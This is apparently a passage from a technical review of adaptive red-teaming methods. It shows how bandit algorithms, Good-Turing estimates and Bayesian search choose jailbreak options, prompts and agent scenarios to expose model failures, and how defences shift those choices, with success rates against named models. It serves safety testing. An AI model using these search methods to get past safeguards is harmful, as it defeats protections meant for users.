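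### When defences make the ranking stale

Defences reduce some options' success rates much more than others', so an old ranking can mislead. With Llama Guard in place, the option that had ranked first fell out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the best. When options were tried in the old order, the success rate within five attempts dropped from 77% to 19%. With the defence, it had already reached 19% after three attempts, so the fourth and fifth options added nothing.

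Thompson sampling recovered only part of the loss. It raised five-attempt success from 19% to 25.4% with Llama Guard and from 51% to 54.8% with SmoothLLM. Both gains are smaller than the variation between request orders, which was 7 and 8 points respectively. With Backtranslation, Thompson sampling raised first-attempt success from 12% to 25.4% but left five-attempt success unchanged. The old list evidently still had good options in its top five, and feedback led the sampler to try them sooner.

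With Llama Guard, Thompson sampling had little feedback to learn from, because it made only about 443 attempts over the 100 requests, or 15 per option, and most of them failed. Combining feedback with language-model ranking worked best, at 34.6%, compared with 28% for the ranking alone. The combined method's results varied by at most 2 points between request orders. GPT-4o ranked the options using their descriptions, which gave a better starting order than past rates alone, and feedback then corrected that order.

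The heavier the prior, the longer Thompson sampling keeps choosing an option that has stopped working. For example, an option may have succeeded 80% of the time before a new defence blocked it completely. If that record counts as five results, the option starts at Beta(5, 2), and its mean falls to 20% after 18 misses in a row. If the record counts as 50 results, the option starts at Beta(41, 11), and the same fall takes 153 misses. The light weight that limited Thompson sampling's performance on DeepSeek is therefore an advantage when the target has changed. A tester could set the weight by first running the top few options on about 20 requests and comparing the results with the old rates.

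Targets can also change because developers respond to what testers find. In the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, some teams attacked coding assistants that other teams defended. Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) report in *RedTWIZ* that their average success rate was 34.9% in the second tournament and 12.3% in the third. They attribute the fall partly to stronger defences, though their own options had also changed. Rates learned in the second tournament would therefore have predicted the third poorly. Shukla and colleagues continue updating during use because, they say, earlier estimates may be out of date.

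### How much options have to differ

Horal and colleagues also compared the three bandit rules directly on three models outside the competition, with seven options. Each simulation divided the first 200 conversations equally among the options, then used one of the rules to allocate another 200. The round-robin baseline divided the second 200 equally too. The table shows success rates for those 200 conversations, as judged by the team's own classifiers.

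| Model | Round-robin | Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.3) | UCB (c = 2) | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 85.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 29.0% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 87.0% |

On Claude, Thompson sampling averaged a 70.5% success rate, compared with 29% for round-robin across the seven options. At least one option must therefore have succeeded 70.5% of the time or more. The options differed so much that 200 conversations of probing were enough to find a good one.

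On Llama, six of the seven options succeeded between 79% and 93% of the time under round-robin, and the other succeeded only 55% of the time. Avoiding that option is about all a bandit can usefully learn there. The gain may also be smaller than reported. The round-robin successes listed for the seven options add up to 164, not the reported total of 156, which would make the baseline 82% and the gain 2 or 3 points. With 200 conversations per rule, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

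The rules spread their queries very differently on Llama. Epsilon-greedy gave one option 147 of the 200 conversations and Thompson sampling gave the same option 121, while UCB gave no option more than 57. All three had almost the same success rate, and Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the competition because it covered more of the options. When they let another bandit choose the topic for each option, UCB stayed close to an equal split because it had too few conversations per topic.

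Concentrating queries can also mislead a tester about where a model is weak. *Red-Bandit*, which chooses among ten styles of prompt, presents the share of queries each style receives as a diagnosis of the target model's weaknesses. But its epsilon-greedy and UCB versions had the same most-used style for only one of four models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, epsilon-greedy gave 71% of its queries to a style that UCB used 10% of the time, and the style UCB used most received under 6% of epsilon-greedy's queries. A style that happens to succeed early can remain the most used under epsilon-greedy because the others are rarely tried. Each style's observed success rate, reported with the number of queries behind it, would be a better diagnosis than its share of queries.

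### More attempts or better choices

The table of Red-Bandit's main results compares success rates with one attempt per request and with ten. The researchers tested it on 104 harmful requests and counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, which is a generous standard. They compared it with Atoxia, a trained prompt generator that does not adapt to the target model during the test.

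| Model | Atoxia | Red-Bandit, epsilon-greedy | Red-Bandit, UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.4% / 92.7% | 35.6% / 97.1% | 30.8% / 98.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.6% / 88.3% | 31.2% / 94.2% | 24.0% / 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.2% / 82.4% | 36.6% / 85.6% | 29.8% / 93.3% |

Red-Bandit did worse than the rival with one attempt and better with ten. The researchers attribute this to exploration, which uses up early attempts and pays off later. However, extra attempts raise the success rate even without learning. If every attempt on GPT-4o independently succeeded 29.8% of the time, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on 97% of requests, more than the 93.3% that UCB achieved. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the true figure without learning would be lower, but the rise from one attempt to ten is still weak evidence that exploration helped.

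Red-Bandit's results on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, also lack a comparison with random choice of style at either attempt budget. A trained classifier judged the replies. Against Llama 2 7B, the UCB version succeeded on 65.5% of requests with 10 attempts and 85.0% with 20. The epsilon-greedy version succeeded on 69.0% with 10 and 83.5% with 20.

The only such comparison tested the epsilon-greedy version on Llama 3.1 8B, with one attempt per request. With the trained prompt generators, random choice succeeded on 55.8% of requests and the bandit on 58.7%, a difference of three requests out of 104. With untrained generators, the rates were 38.5% and 50.9%, a difference of 13 requests. The second gain is more convincing, though part of it could still be luck. Training may have made all the styles more effective and left less difference between them for the bandit to exploit, as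 in the Llama test of *RedTWIZ*.

### Too many options to try each one

Adding options makes it more likely that a very good one is among them, but leaves fewer queries for each. Splitting the results by type of request also leaves less data for each estimate. Wen and colleagues keep a separate UCB score for each combination of option and risk category, since an option may suit some kinds of harm better than others. With 16 options and ten categories, 2,000 queries would average 12.5 results per combination.

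*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines one of about 50,500 harmful requests with one of about 13,300 tactics, which gives some 670 million possible combinations. Instead of estimating a separate success rate for each combination, it uses a small neural network to predict success from the embeddings of the request and the tactic, so a result on one combination also changes the predictions for similar ones. This approach is called a contextual bandit, and the network plays the role of the surrogate in active search.

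At each step, the method takes 500 combinations at random. For each one, the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², which is larger for combinations unlike those already tried. The method then draws a score for each combination from the normal distribution N(μ, σ²) and queries the one with the highest score. This is Thompson sampling with a network in place of separate Beta distributions. After a success, the method blocks that exact combination, so it has to find new ones.

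The baseline chose combinations at random. Both methods had 10,000 queries per model, with a classifier as the judge. The researchers tried a cautious version, which explores more, and an aggressive one.

| Model | Random | Cautious | Aggressive | Lift, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% | 3.0 |

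Of the four studies, this one provides the strongest evidence that adaptive choice beats random choice on language models, because it has a clear baseline, equal budgets and differences far too large to be chance. The lift was also greatest on the model where random choice did worst, which is encouraging for rarer failures, though three models are too few to establish a pattern. But 8.8% is still far above the 0.1% rates considered earlier. At 0.1%, 10,000 random queries would have given the network only about ten hits to learn from.

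Much of the aggressive version's extra success came from repeating the same requests with different tactics. On Llama 3 70B, it had 4,500 hits covering 1,052 different requests, while random choice had 876 hits covering 864. The cautious version had only 1,552 hits but covered 1,321 requests, so a tester who counts each request once would prefer it.

A network trained on one model was partly useful on another. With no further training, an aggressive network trained on Llama 3 70B succeeded on 55.5% of queries to Mistral 7B, almost as many as one trained on Mistral itself. The Mistral-trained network succeeded on 25.4% of queries to Llama, well above random choice but far below the 45.0% from training on Llama. Like a historical ranking, a transferred network is therefore a reasonable starting point that may need correcting with new results.

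The choice of bandit rule mattered less than the exploration setting. When Zymet and colleagues replaced Thompson sampling with UCB on Mistral, the final success rate was about 75%, compared with about 78% for their most aggressive Thompson version.

### How many queries it takes to tell options apart

A tester can estimate in advance whether a bandit is likely to learn enough. Suppose two options receive the same number of queries, and the tester wants a 95% chance that the better one is ahead. If their true rates are 30% and 10%, about 20 queries each are enough. For 30% and 20%, it takes about 100 each. For 3% and 2%, it takes about 1,300 each, or 2,600 in total, which exceeds a budget of 2,000.

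These numbers fit the results above. The probing stage in *RedTWIZ* gave each option about 29 conversations, enough to find the large differences on Claude but not the small ones on Llama. Splitting 2,000 queries equally among 30 options gives each about 67, which can separate strong options from weak ones but cannot rank the strong ones reliably. A precise ranking is often unnecessary, because choosing an option with a 29% hit rate over one with 30% hardly changes the number of hits.

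When failures are rare, it is harder to learn which option is best, unless one is far better than the rest. If nine options succeed once in 1,000 queries and a tenth succeeds once in 100, an equal split of 2,000 queries yields about two hits from the tenth option and two from all the others together. After using the whole budget, the tester would have only a hint of which option to favour. Records from similar models, or a surrogate that shares results between options, could then help more than the choice among epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling.

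## Finding distinct failures in prompt pools and generated prompts

A search that aims only to maximise hits can keep returning to the same failure. In Zymet and colleagues' aggressive search of Llama 3 70B, most hits were on requests that had already succeeded. Paraphrases can make this much worse. Suppose a pool holds 300 rewordings of one request that the model always answers, along with 20 prompts that each expose a different weakness. After its first hit on a rewording, a greedy search with 200 queries could use all its remaining queries on other rewordings. It would report nearly 200 hits but show the developer only one problem to fix.

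A success rate is the same whether a method finds many weaknesses or triggers one repeatedly, as *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. To count distinct failures, a tester needs a rule for when two failures are the same. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) lays a 25-by-25 grid over a space of behaviours and records the cells in which each of five models fails. All five failed in 28 cells, and in 64 others only one model did. A coarser grid would count some of these failures as the same, so a count of distinct failures is hard to interpret without knowing the rule.

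### Less credit for familiar failures

If the tester can list the kinds of failure in advance, the simplest remedy is to change what the search maximises. Nguyen and Garnett, in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, replace the number of hits with

value of a search = sum over kinds of log(1 + hits of that kind)

Ten hits of one kind score log 11 = 2.40, five hits of each of two kinds score 3.58, and one hit of each of ten kinds scores 6.93. Any function that rises more and more slowly would have a similar effect.

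Suppose a tester has found seven failures involving fraud and none involving weapons. An eighth fraud failure would add log 9 − log 8 = 0.12, while a first weapons failure would add log 2 = 0.69. A prompt with a 50% chance of a fraud failure is worth 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06, and a prompt with a 10% chance of a weapons failure is worth 0.07. The tester should query the second prompt, although it is only one-fifth as likely to produce a failure.

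Choosing the largest immediate gain is again a greedy policy, so Nguyen and Garnett adapt ENS to plan ahead. Because each extra hit of one kind is worth less than the one before, they can no longer value the batch that ENS plans for the remaining budget by summing probabilities. Instead, they estimate how many hits of each kind the batch would produce on average and take the logarithm of those averages. This slightly overstates the batch's value but is quick to compute.

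The method was tested on drug searches in which compounds from 4, 9 or 14 activity classes were mixed with 100,000 others. Each search used 500 queries. The table gives the average logarithmic score over 20 searches. "Rotating greedy" aims each query at the next class in turn.

| Target classes | ENS, counting hits | Rotating greedy | Logarithmic, greedy | Logarithmic, planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
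| 4 | 10.3 | 10.9 | 11.7 | 13.3 |
| 9 | 13.8 | 18.7 | 19.1 | 23.4 |
| 14 | 17.0 | 24.9 | 27.4 | 31.5 |

With nine classes, ENS's score is equivalent to finding about 3.6 compounds in each class, and the planning version's score is equivalent to finding about 12.4. Rotating through the classes achieved about half of the planning version's improvement in score over ENS, with almost no extra computation.

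With nine classes, the planning version found fewer active compounds than ENS, 269 against 415. The paper prints the same 269, with the same standard error, for 14 classes, so one of the entries is probably a copying error. A version that used the square root of the count, which penalises repetition less, found 304 compounds with nine classes and still scored 21.1 on the logarithmic measure. A tester who wants failures for retraining might accept that compromise. For a tester who wants a list of weaknesses to fix, finding a third fewer hits hardly matters if most of the missing ones were repeats.

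The method assumes that the tester knows how many kinds of failure there are. A standard list of harm categories would supply that number, and the tester can often tell a prompt's category before running it. But the search gives no credit for finding an unlisted kind of failure. Adding an "other" category wouldn't help much, because after a few finds the search would count every further unlisted failure as a kind already found.

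### The chance that the next failure is new

Ecologists face the same difficulty when they don't know how many species live in a forest. A common solution dates from the Second World War, when I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on German ciphers. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next draw is a new kind = kinds seen exactly once / number of draws

Suppose 200 randomly drawn queries produce 30 harmful outputs of 12 kinds, five of which appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next query reveals a new kind of failure is 5/200, or 2.5%. The 200 includes queries that produced harmless outputs, though these outputs aren't counted as kinds.

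To see why this works, suppose a kind of failure appears with probability P on each draw. The chance that n draws miss it and the next one finds it is P(1 − P)^n. The chance that it appears exactly once in n draws is nP(1 − P)^(n−1), and dividing by n gives P(1 − P)^(n−1), which is almost the same. Summed over all kinds, these differences make the estimate too high by at most 1/n on average. The tester can compute the estimate without knowing how many kinds exist or how common they are.

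*Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) bounds the estimate's error for any mix of kinds. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 36 percentage points after 200 draws and 11 points after 2,000. The typical error is far smaller, at about one point when five kinds have each been seen once in 200 draws.

### Choosing where to look

Bubeck and colleagues use the estimate to choose among sources. Their problem came from power grids, where operators have perhaps tens of minutes to find as many dangerous faults as possible among more than 100,000 potential faults. The sources are several rough methods for selecting faults to simulate, and each tends to yield a different small set. For a language model, the sources could be attack families, topics or models that write test prompts.

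Their rule, Good-UCB, gives each source the score

kinds seen once / n + C√(log(4t) / n)

where n is the number of queries to that source, t is the total number of queries and C sets the size of the exploration bonus. A kind counts only if it has appeared once across all the sources together.

Suppose a tester has sent 100 queries to each of two sources. Source A has produced 40 harmful outputs of three kinds, and source B has produced five, each of a different kind. The bandit rules described earlier would favour A because its success rate is higher. Good-UCB favours B because A's estimated chance of producing a new kind is zero and B's is 5%. If 20 more queries to B repeat all five kinds and find no new ones, B's estimate falls to zero too.

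This decline separates discovery from an ordinary bandit problem. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) notes that a source can be very good for a few queries and then useless. The decline also makes early mistakes less serious, because a tester who neglects a good source can still find its failures later.

Adaptive allocation's advantage over dividing queries equally depends on how unequal the sources are. Bubeck and colleagues simulated seven large sources in which the share of interesting items halved from one source to the next, from 51.2% down to 0.8%. By their formulas, equal division needs twice as many queries as the best policy to reduce undiscovered interesting items to at most 0.8% of each source. Good-UCB's performance approaches that of the best policy as the sources grow, and it beat equal division even when each source had only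 128 items.

The bonus can be too large when failures are rare. With C = 0.5, the value in that simulation, a source that has received 200 of 2,000 queries gets a bonus of about 10.6 percentage points, which would far outweigh an estimate of 2.5%. In a simulation with rarer items, Bubeck and colleagues found that C = 0.02 worked better than C = 0.1. The theory also assumes that sources don't share items. If they do, always querying the source with the highest chance of a new find can be slightly worse than another strategy, even if the tester knows every source's exact chance.

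Researchers have applied Good-Turing estimation to AI models, but apparently not to choose where to look for a language model's failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies it to facts in training data, and *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses it to estimate how well data cover the situations a deployed system will encounter.

The closest application to red teaming concerns when to stop testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) computes an upper bound on the chance that the next run shows a new kind of failure. The tester can check this bound after every run and stop whenever it is low enough. The paper tests the bound on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures a language model had sorted into 538 categories. The bound was tighter than standard Good-Turing bounds, but it still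 took 3,045 sessions on average to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one session in ten would reveal something new, even though the true chance was only about 15% at the start. If harmful outputs were as varied as these coding failures, a tester with 2,000 queries could therefore expect to finish with many kinds of failure unseen.

Li and colleagues' method can also handle adaptive testing if the tester knows how much each task's share of the test differs from its share of real use. A new failure from a category the tester sampled at five times its normal rate counts as one fifth of a discovery. They suggest a bandit version for future work, but it would aim to certify one of several models as safe with few runs.

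### Bayesian red teaming in 2023

Adaptive searches for varied failures in language models predate most of this work. Lee and colleagues start with a large pool of prompts and a classifier that scores the offensiveness of each reply from −1 to 1, counting anything above zero as a failure. A Gaussian process predicts the scores of untested prompts from their embeddings. Each prompt's value is then

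predicted score − λ × overlap with the failures already found

The overlap measure, Self-BLEU, is high when texts in a set share many words and short phrases. To keep the failures varied, the search adjusts the weight λ as it runs.

The search picks prompts by expected improvement, the average amount by which a prompt would beat the best score so far, with shortfalls counted as zero. If a prompt is equally likely to score 0.4 above or 0.4 below that best score, its expected improvement is 0.2. Lee and colleagues adapted this to a search for many failures by treating every failing score as zero when they compute the score to beat, so a very offensive reply does not raise the threshold for later prompts.

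One version searches only the pool, and another also changes a few words in the prompts, using a second Gaussian process to choose the edits. The table gives the percentage of 20,000 queries that drew an offensive reply from BlenderBot 3B, a chatbot from about 2020. "Most offensive first" queries the prompts that the classifier rates as most offensive, without learning from the replies. "Pool search with ratings" adds those ratings to the Gaussian process's inputs.

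| Pool | Random | Pool search | Most offensive first | Pool search with ratings | Trained generator | Edited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom (1 million) | 0.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 39.1 |
| OPT-66B (500,000) | 4.2 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 52.5 | 41.9 | 70.8 |
| ConvAI2 (116,000) | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 16.4 | 44.0 |
| Empathetic Dialogues (63,000) | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 41.3 |
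| Bot Adversarial Dialogue (63,000) | 25.2 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 52.6 | 65.2 |

Pool search beat random choice on every pool, by factors of 2 to 13. But sorting the prompts by offensiveness did about as well or better on four of the five, and on three of them adding adaptive search to the offensiveness ratings gained less than one percentage point. Scoring the prompts takes little compute and can evidently replace much of the learning from replies.

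Some searches were also running out of failures to find. At a random hit rate of 1.1%, ConvAI2 contains about 1,300 failing prompts, so even a perfect search could not have exceeded a hit rate of about 6.4%. Pool search found 860 of them, roughly two thirds. Edited prompts were not limited to those in the pool, which explains part of their large advantage. They also beat the trained generator, a language model that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on failing prompts after running the whole pool through the chatbot, which took up to a million extra queries.

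On all five pools, the edited failures shared fewer words and phrases with each other than the failures found by random choice did. This is weak evidence that the failures are distinct, because two prompts can share no words and still expose the same weakness.

The main reason for caution is that the targets are old. Besides BlenderBot, Lee and colleagues tested other early chatbots and two characters built on GPT-3.5. One of the characters, a "friend", gave offensive replies to 10.7% of random prompts from the last pool in the table and to 40.4% of those chosen by pool search. Chatbots that reply in kind to rude messages are a different problem from models trained to refuse harmful requests. When they removed the offensive prompts from the Bloom pool, the hit rate for pool search with ratings on BlenderBot fell from 12.4% to 6.4%, against 0.6% for random choice.

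### Searching a fixed set of questions

*ProEval*, the project described earlier, provides more recent evidence from a much stronger model. Huang and colleagues search a pool in two steps. They keep only the prompts for which

predicted failure score + β × standard deviation ≥ threshold

and then query the one with the largest variance. With a threshold of 0.5 and β = 0, a prompt with a score of 0.55 and a variance of 0.04 comes before one with a score of 0.9 and a variance of 0.01. The rule doesn't seek the most certain failure. It looks for the least understood prompt among the probable failures, which should push it away from near-copies of what it has already tried.

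Each method ran ten searches of 100 queries against Gemini 2.5 Flash. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several unstated reasoning steps, 48.0% of the chosen questions produced a wrong answer, compared with 17.3% of random ones, a lift of 2.8. On the grade-school mathematics set GSM8K, the rates were 30.0% and 7.0%, a lift of 4.3.

However, the chosen questions were more alike than random ones. Their embedding diversity, which measures how widely texts spread in meaning, was 0.71 on StrategyQA and 0.70 on GSM8K, against 1.00 for random choice on both. They were spread slightly more evenly over topics than the random ones, so the search did not stay within one topic. Without a count of distinct weaknesses, we can't tell how much of the lift would remain if each weakness were counted once.

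These failures were reasoning errors rather than harmful outputs. They were common even when questions were chosen at random, and the model ran at temperature zero, so one query was nearly enough to show whether it failed a question. A search for harmful outputs that occur at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have far fewer hits to learn from, and each miss would be less conclusive.

### Failures of world models

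*Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptive search on world models. A world model predicts what will happen after an action rather than producing text, and robots can use it to plan. The searches looked for ordinary starting conditions that lead to very wrong predictions. The largest test had 12,016 starting conditions for a simulated block-pushing task, with 64 queries per search and 64 searches per method.

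Random search found a prediction error above a fixed threshold in 10.9% of searches. A Gaussian process with the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule did so in 40.6%, and the researchers' own method, BasinLens, in 54.7%. BasinLens combines the Gaussian process with small changes to the worst conditions found so far, such as moving one object. Both improvements over random search are large, but BasinLens's lead over plain UCB on this measure could be due to chance (p = 0.061).

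Adaptive search did not always perform best. In four tests on Atari games, random search or UCB did best. On a smaller grid of combined conditions, random search found one of the worst 5% of conditions in 82.8% of searches and standard BasinLens did so in 80.3%, although two variants of BasinLens exceeded 96%. Shi and colleagues suggest that small changes help most when the conditions have several distinct parts that interact. Prompts might fit that description if the tester varies topic, language and system prompt separately, but nobody has shown that they do.

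The researchers also reran selected conditions with new random seeds to check whether the large errors had been luck. The average error was 1.31, modestly higher than the 1.19 for the default starting condition. To check whether the failures formed regions, they tested conditions one step away from the worst finds. These had an average error of 1.25, about twice that around randomly chosen conditions. A red-teamer could run similar checks by drawing new outputs for each failing prompt and then testing a few close variants. If the variants fail too, the tester has found one weakness rather than several.

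### When the search writes its own prompts

Searching a fixed pool can find only the failures already in it, so Huang and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro write new questions. In their guided version, the search selects questions that the target will probably get wrong, and Gemini uses them as examples for writing a harder one. In the topic-aware version, a UCB rule also chooses a topic, and Gemini has to carry the examples' difficulty over to that topic. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, followed by embedding diversity.

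| Method | StrategyQA style | GSM8K style |
|---|---|---|
| Generator without examples | 30.3% / 0.57 | 7.3% / 0.78 |
| Random examples | 22.3% / 0.98 | 6.3% / 1.00 |
| Selected examples | 40.3% / 0.95 | 27.7% / 0.99 |
| Selected examples, chosen topic | 26.0% / 1.00 | 31.3% / 0.95 |

The fairest comparison is between random and selected examples, because everything else is the same. Selecting the examples multiplied the failure rate by 1.8 on one task and 4.4 on the other, and barely reduced diversity. The generated questions were also much more varied than those from pool search.

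In the StrategyQA test, though, the unguided generator beat the topic-aware search, 30.3% to 26.0%. Its questions were the least diverse in the table, so it may have repeated a few tricks that worked. The result also looks unusual, because when five other models wrote the questions, unguided generation succeeded only 6.5% to 15.1% of the time against the same target, and topic-aware search did better with all five. Using different embeddings, topic-aware search reached 33.0% even with Gemini 3 Pro.

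Huang and colleagues checked 80 generated questions by hand and found that the generator's own answer was wrong for eight. In five of those cases the target had made the same mistake, so the experiment missed a real failure each time. In another, the target's answer was right but its reasoning was flawed. Harmful outputs usually have no answer key, but a judge can make similar mistakes on unfamiliar prompts.

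When a search writes its own prompts, prevalence has no fixed meaning because there is no fixed pool in which to measure it. The natural baseline is unguided generation, whose hit rate depends on the generator. On StrategyQA-style questions, the hit rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 15.1% with GPT-5 as the generator and 6.5% with Gemma 3 27B. A lift over this baseline is only informative if both methods use the same generator and the same budget, including the computation used to write prompts.

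Generating prompts also changes planning, because ENS has no probabilities to add up for prompts that don't exist yet. A tester could have the generator write 200 candidates, use the surrogate to pick 20, and repeat this with the new results. ENS could then plan within each set of candidates, but it would not account for the value of information that helps the generator write better ones later. Good-UCB avoids this problem because it needs only sources to draw from, and a generator with a given topic or set of examples can be one.

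Scoring each topic by the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once could also improve on the topic choice in *ProEval*, where the UCB rule rewards any failure and can keep returning to a topic that yields the same failure. The new score would move the search to other topics as soon as failures began to repeat. The estimate assumes that a source stays the same, so the tester would have to discount old results whenever the examples changed.

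The tester also cannot use failures in generated prompts to bound how often users will encounter failures. The correction by Li and colleagues requires knowing how often each tested task occurs in real use, which is unknown for prompts that a model invents. A tester who needs such a bound should set aside part of the budget for prompts drawn at random from real use.

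## Auditing agents when runs are costly and harms unequal

An agent run uses far more computation than a short reply, and the amount varies from run to run. Agent failures also vary more in how much harm they do. For example, an airline agent that cancels the wrong ticket does more damage than one that misreads a timetable. If no program can check what the agent did, a person may have to read the whole record, which can cost more than the run itself.

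### What it costs to run an agent and read its record

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as coding agents on 500 tasks, four times each. The agents used over 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code. On average, the most expensive of the four runs on a task used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The models' predictions of token use correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use (0.39 at best) and were usually too low. Models also tended to use more tokens on tasks that all of them failed, so a search that is good at finding failures may cost more than one would expect from the number of runs.

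When runs are expensive, auditors can repeat them only a few times. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) tested ten models on security exercises, with only three runs per model on each exercise. Average use ranged from 8.8 million to 58.1 million tokens per run. With three runs, an auditor has a 73% chance of missing a failure that occurs one time in ten.

Reading the record of a run can cost even more than the run itself. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by agents that search the web. The average record held 65,100 tokens, or roughly 49,000 words, which would take a person more than three hours to read at 250 words a minute. A reviewer could skim the web pages and other tool output, which made up about three quarters of the record, but reading the agent's reasoning would still take about 45 minutes. At almost any wage, those 45 minutes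 would cost more than the average run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which cost $1.84.

Language models can do some of the reading, but they cost money and make mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) used a model to read the records, and the budget covered only 96 of them. In 59% of failed runs, Liang and colleagues' best automated auditor, built on GPT-5.5, located the decisive error within the range that experts accepted.

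### Weighting failures by their impact

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested a way to concentrate a small budget of runs on serious failures. They used 70 airline scenarios, 50 from the benchmark τ-bench and 20 of their own. In each scenario, an agent handles a simulated customer's request. Each has a fixed impact score based on what the task requires.

| What the task requires | Impact |
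|---|---|
| An irreversible action | 5 |
| A change to a booking, with payment or confirmation | 4 |
| A change to a booking, without either | 3 |
| Only looking up information | 1 |

The goal is to maximise the total impact of the failed runs. The method is a form of Thompson sampling that also takes impact into account. It runs the scenario with the highest value of

impact × θ

Here θ is the failure probability drawn for the scenario, from a Beta distribution that combines the scenario's own results with a prediction p̂:

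θ ~ Beta(1 + 2p̂ + failures, 1 + 2(1 − p̂) + successes)

The prediction comes from a logistic regression on features of the task, such as whether it involves a payment or a change of date. The method refits the regression to all the results after every run, so it can estimate the risk of scenarios it has never tried. The prediction is given the same weight as two runs, so a scenario's own results soon outweigh it.

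Suppose the regression predicts a 40% failure rate for two scenarios. One has an impact of 5 and no results yet, so its distribution is Beta(1.8, 2.2) and its average score is 5 × 0.45 = 2.25. The other is a lookup with an impact of 1 that has failed three times out of three, so its distribution is Beta(4.8, 2.2) and its average score is 0.69. The method can choose the lookup only if the first scenario's draw is below 0.2.

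### Results on 824 recorded runs

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested the method on 824 recorded runs, 6 to 17 per scenario. In each of 30 replays, they shuffled the runs within each scenario and revealed the next one whenever a policy chose that scenario. They compared each policy with an oracle that has access to every outcome and takes the highest-impact failures first. The table gives the percentage of the oracle's total impact that each policy achieved.

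| Policy | 50 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24.9 | 26.4 | 37.0 | 81.2 |
| Observed failure rate | 66.5 | 76.0 | 70.4 | 99.9 |
| Impact × observed failure rate | 82.1 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 99.9 |
| Thompson sampling without task features | 81.8 | 77.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |
| Thompson sampling with task features | 86.1 | 79.7 | 90.1 | 99.7 |

At 50 runs, the full method achieved 3.5 times the impact of uniform allocation. The simple rule in the third row achieved most of that gain. It multiplies impact by the observed failure rate, treats untried scenarios as certain to fail, and chooses at random one time in ten. The full method beat the simple rule by about 10 impact points, equivalent to two irreversible failures. Thompson sampling was clearly better than the simple rule at 300 and 500 runs, but with that many runs the task features made no difference.

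The 3.5-fold gain comes from finding more failures and from finding failures with higher impact. The reported failures per dollar imply that uniform allocation found about 22 failures in 50 runs and the full method about 44. The average impact per failure rose from about 2.9 to 4.9. Much of this rise in impact required no learning, because the tester knows the impact scores before the first run.

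Failures were also very common, at about 42% of all runs, so no policy could have found more than about 2.3 times as many failures as uniform allocation. The agent was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a current agent would probably fail less often. If only 1% of runs failed, 50 uniformly allocated runs would produce 0.5 failures on average, which would give the regression almost nothing to learn from.

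Every failed run counted, including repeats of the same scenario, so the 50 runs could have come from a few scenarios. The policies converged at 700 runs because the replay was running out of recorded failures. In live testing, a policy could keep rerunning a failing scenario, so the replay can't show how large the advantage would be over many live runs.

At 50 runs, the method also achieved five times as much impact per dollar as uniform allocation, but this counts only spending on the simulated customer and leaves out the agent, which is normally the main expense.

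### Choosing weights and allowing for cost

The impact score depends on what the task requires, not on what the agent did. Wrongly refusing to make an irreversible booking therefore scores 5, while cancelling a ticket during a simple lookup scores 1, even though the second failure is much more alarming for a safety audit. A tester could use the task-based score to choose runs, then rescore each failure by its actual consequences.

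The choice of impact weights also affects which scenario comes first. Suppose a lookup fails 30% of the time and a payment 2% of the time. With impacts of 1 and 5, the lookup has the higher expected impact, 0.30 against 0.10. If the tester instead considers a failed payment 100 times as bad as a failed lookup, the payment's expected impact is 2.0 and it should come first. It is therefore worth checking whether the plan changes under other reasonable weights.

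Active search can use the same weights. In the ENS score, a tester can multiply each probability by the item's impact I:

score(x) = I(x) p(x | D) + E[ sum of the k − 1 largest I(x′) p(x′ | D′) ]

If runs differ in cost, a simple approach is to rank scenarios by expected impact per dollar, much like the box-searching rule described earlier. Suppose two scenarios each fail 10% of the time. One has an impact of 5 and costs $10 per run, and the other has an impact of 3 and costs $2. The expected impact per dollar is 0.05 for the first and 0.15 for the second. The cost of a run should include reading its record. If reading costs $100, the difference between a $2 run and a $10 run hardly matters, and the more important choice is which records to read.

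### Choosing which actions a person reads

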